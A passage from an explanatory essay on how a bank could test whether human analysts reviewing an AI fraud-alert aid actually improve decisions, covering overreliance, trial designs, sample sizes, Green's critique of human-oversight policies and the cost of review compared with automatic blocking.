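The bank can use the analyst's first answer to separate the wrong blocks she had already decided on from those she switched to after seeing the score. Studies such as *From Text to Trust* (2025) count both as overreliance. The analyst may have guessed that the aid flagged the payment, so her first answer is not quite an unaided judgement, and an occasional test without any aid is still useful.

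Counting how often reviewers change their judgements doesn't show whether the changes were correct. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of people who assess computer security alerts, automatically logged each time someone changed an initial judgement after reading the AI's explanation. If two analysts each change 20 answers, one may have corrected 15 mistakes and made five new ones, while the other corrected five and made 15 new ones.

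The bank will also have to collect its own figures, because few are available elsewhere. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, uses a median review time of 6 minutes and notes that no public source exists for this number. Its figures for how often analysts are right are also assumptions, and the paper warns that all its staffing results depend on them.

### A trial before adoption

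A randomised trial could start with old payments whose outcome the bank already knows, so that no customer suffers from a bad design. If the procedure does well there, the bank can try it on live payments.

The bank should divide its analysts into four groups. One works as usual, one expects questions about its decisions, one judges each payment before seeing the score, and one does both. Comparing the groups would show whether each remedy works and, with enough analysts, whether the two conflict.

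All four groups should hear that accuracy matters and that the bank records their decisions. This would make the comparison fairer than the one in the 2000 flight-simulator experiment.

Randomising payments, so that every analyst uses the new procedure for some cases and the old one for others, can bias the results because habits carry over, even if this design seems more efficient. An analyst who has written down her reasons for five payments may check the sixth more carefully even if the software does not prompt her to. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show mathematically that randomising individual decisions gives biased results when people's reliance on an aid changes with experience. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

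They propose that some people have the aid throughout, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. They designed this to test whether an aid helps, but the same plan would suit a new review step. The invented figures below show what the bank might find in the fourth month:

| Analysts' use of the new procedure | Wrongly flagged payments they block |
|---|---|
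| Never | 30% |
| Started this month | 18% |
| Since the first month | 26% |
| Stopped this month, after three months | 28% |

New users have an error rate 12 percentage points lower than analysts who have never used the procedure. For long-term users the difference is only four points, so eight points of the benefit have worn off with habit. A one-afternoon trial would have measured the 12-point benefit but not the decline. The last group does slightly better than analysts who never used the procedure, which would suggest that they learned something lasting.

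The plan needs many analysts because it spreads them over many small groups. Wang and Baiocchi advise that with few participants, it may be better to have half use the new method throughout and the other half not use it at all. The bank could then compare the two halves each month, but it would be harder to tell whether a shrinking benefit came from habit or from a change in the payments.

Even the simpler trial needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 30% to 20%, the bank would need about 290 wrongly flagged payments in each half if every decision were independent. Three analysts could review that many in a few weeks. But an analyst's decisions are not independent, because someone who is careless on one payment tends to be careless on others. If each analyst reviews 100 such payments and differences between analysts account for 5% of the variation,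 the bank needs about 1,730 payments and 18 analysts in each half.

With 36 analysts in four groups of nine, the bank can test each remedy by comparing the 18 people who have it with the 18 who don't. Testing whether the remedies interfere with each other would take about four times as many people, assuming an effect of the same size, and few banks could do that alone.

Omission errors need separate treatment. The trial can test whether analysts notice unflagged frauds by including some among the payments they open, but it can't show whether anyone would have opened those payments in ordinary work.

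### Can human review give false security?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would require evidence of this kind before an organisation relies on human review at all. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably do what the policies ask. The policies then create a false sense of security. Agencies adopt poor algorithms because they expect a person to catch the errors, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the leaders who chose the algorithm.

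Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blame could be misplaced in a similar way at the bank. If managers set an alert threshold that creates 78 hours of checking and then pay for only 20, the analyst blamed for a missed fraud is not its main cause.

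Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a particular decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement first with laypeople, then with practitioners. The agency would publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. It would then monitor how staff used it. At a private bank, the board or regulator could demand the same evidence.

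Part of Green's argument does not fit alerts about rare events. Green holds that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only if people often overrode it, they should improve it or stop using it. But frequent overrides are normal in a search for rare events and do not mean the aid is broken. The bank's analysts should override 85% of alerts, yet the aid is valuable because it narrows 10,000 payments to 585 that include nine tenths of the fraud.

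There is also evidence that human review can help in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues see the child-welfare workers' resistance to wrong risk scores as a warning against full automation, which would have acted on all of them. The workers could look at the family's records as well as the score, something the first screen in the bank's procedure also allows. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools in courts was associated with small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. The studies were not randomised, so other changes in those courts could explain the reductions.

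Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defend human oversight but accept much of Green's criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and that it needs several layers. At the bank, analysts would decide individual payments, another team would monitor overall error rates and adjust the aid, and compliance staff would enforce legal duties. Gaube's group is more hopeful about oversight than Green, but both would reject a review step whose only evidence of review is that a person clicked a button.

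Green's standard is hard to meet, even for a well-run bank. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) describes a fairly consistent finding that a person using an aid does no better than whichever of the two does better alone. So the bank should compare its reviewers' performance with that of both the aid alone and the old review procedure.

Blocking all 585 flagged payments automatically would stop 90 frauds and wrongly block 495 customers, at a cost of $24,750. Having analysts check every alert costs about $2,900, and wrongly blocking 3% of the honest payments, the rate *PixSim* assumes, adds about $700. Each fraud the analysts let through costs another $1,000, so human review is cheaper only if they catch at least 69 of the 90 frauds, or about 77%.

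*PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments from stolen accounts but only 55% of flagged scam payments, which a fraudster has talked the customer into making. If so, and if alerts for both kinds of fraud are equally precise, human review would save the bank money on stolen accounts and lose money on scams. The calculation assumes that a wrongful block costs $50, which may be far too little when the blocked payment is a tenant's rent. If a wrongful block cost $100, analysts would need to stop only about half of the flagged frauds for review to be worthwhile.
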